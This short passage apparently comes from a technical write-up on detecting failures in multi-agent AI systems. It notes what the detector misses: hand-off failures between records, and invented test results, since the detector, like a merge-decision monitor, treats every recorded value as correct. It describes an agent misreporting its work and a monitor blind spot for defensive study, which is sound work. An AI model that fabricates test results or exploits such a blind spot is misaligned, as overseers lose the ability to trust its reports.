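The definitions also do not cover failures between two records, such as when a system saves one agent's result but never starts the next agent. Like the monitor for merge decisions, the detector treats every recorded value as correct, so it does not flag an invented test result.
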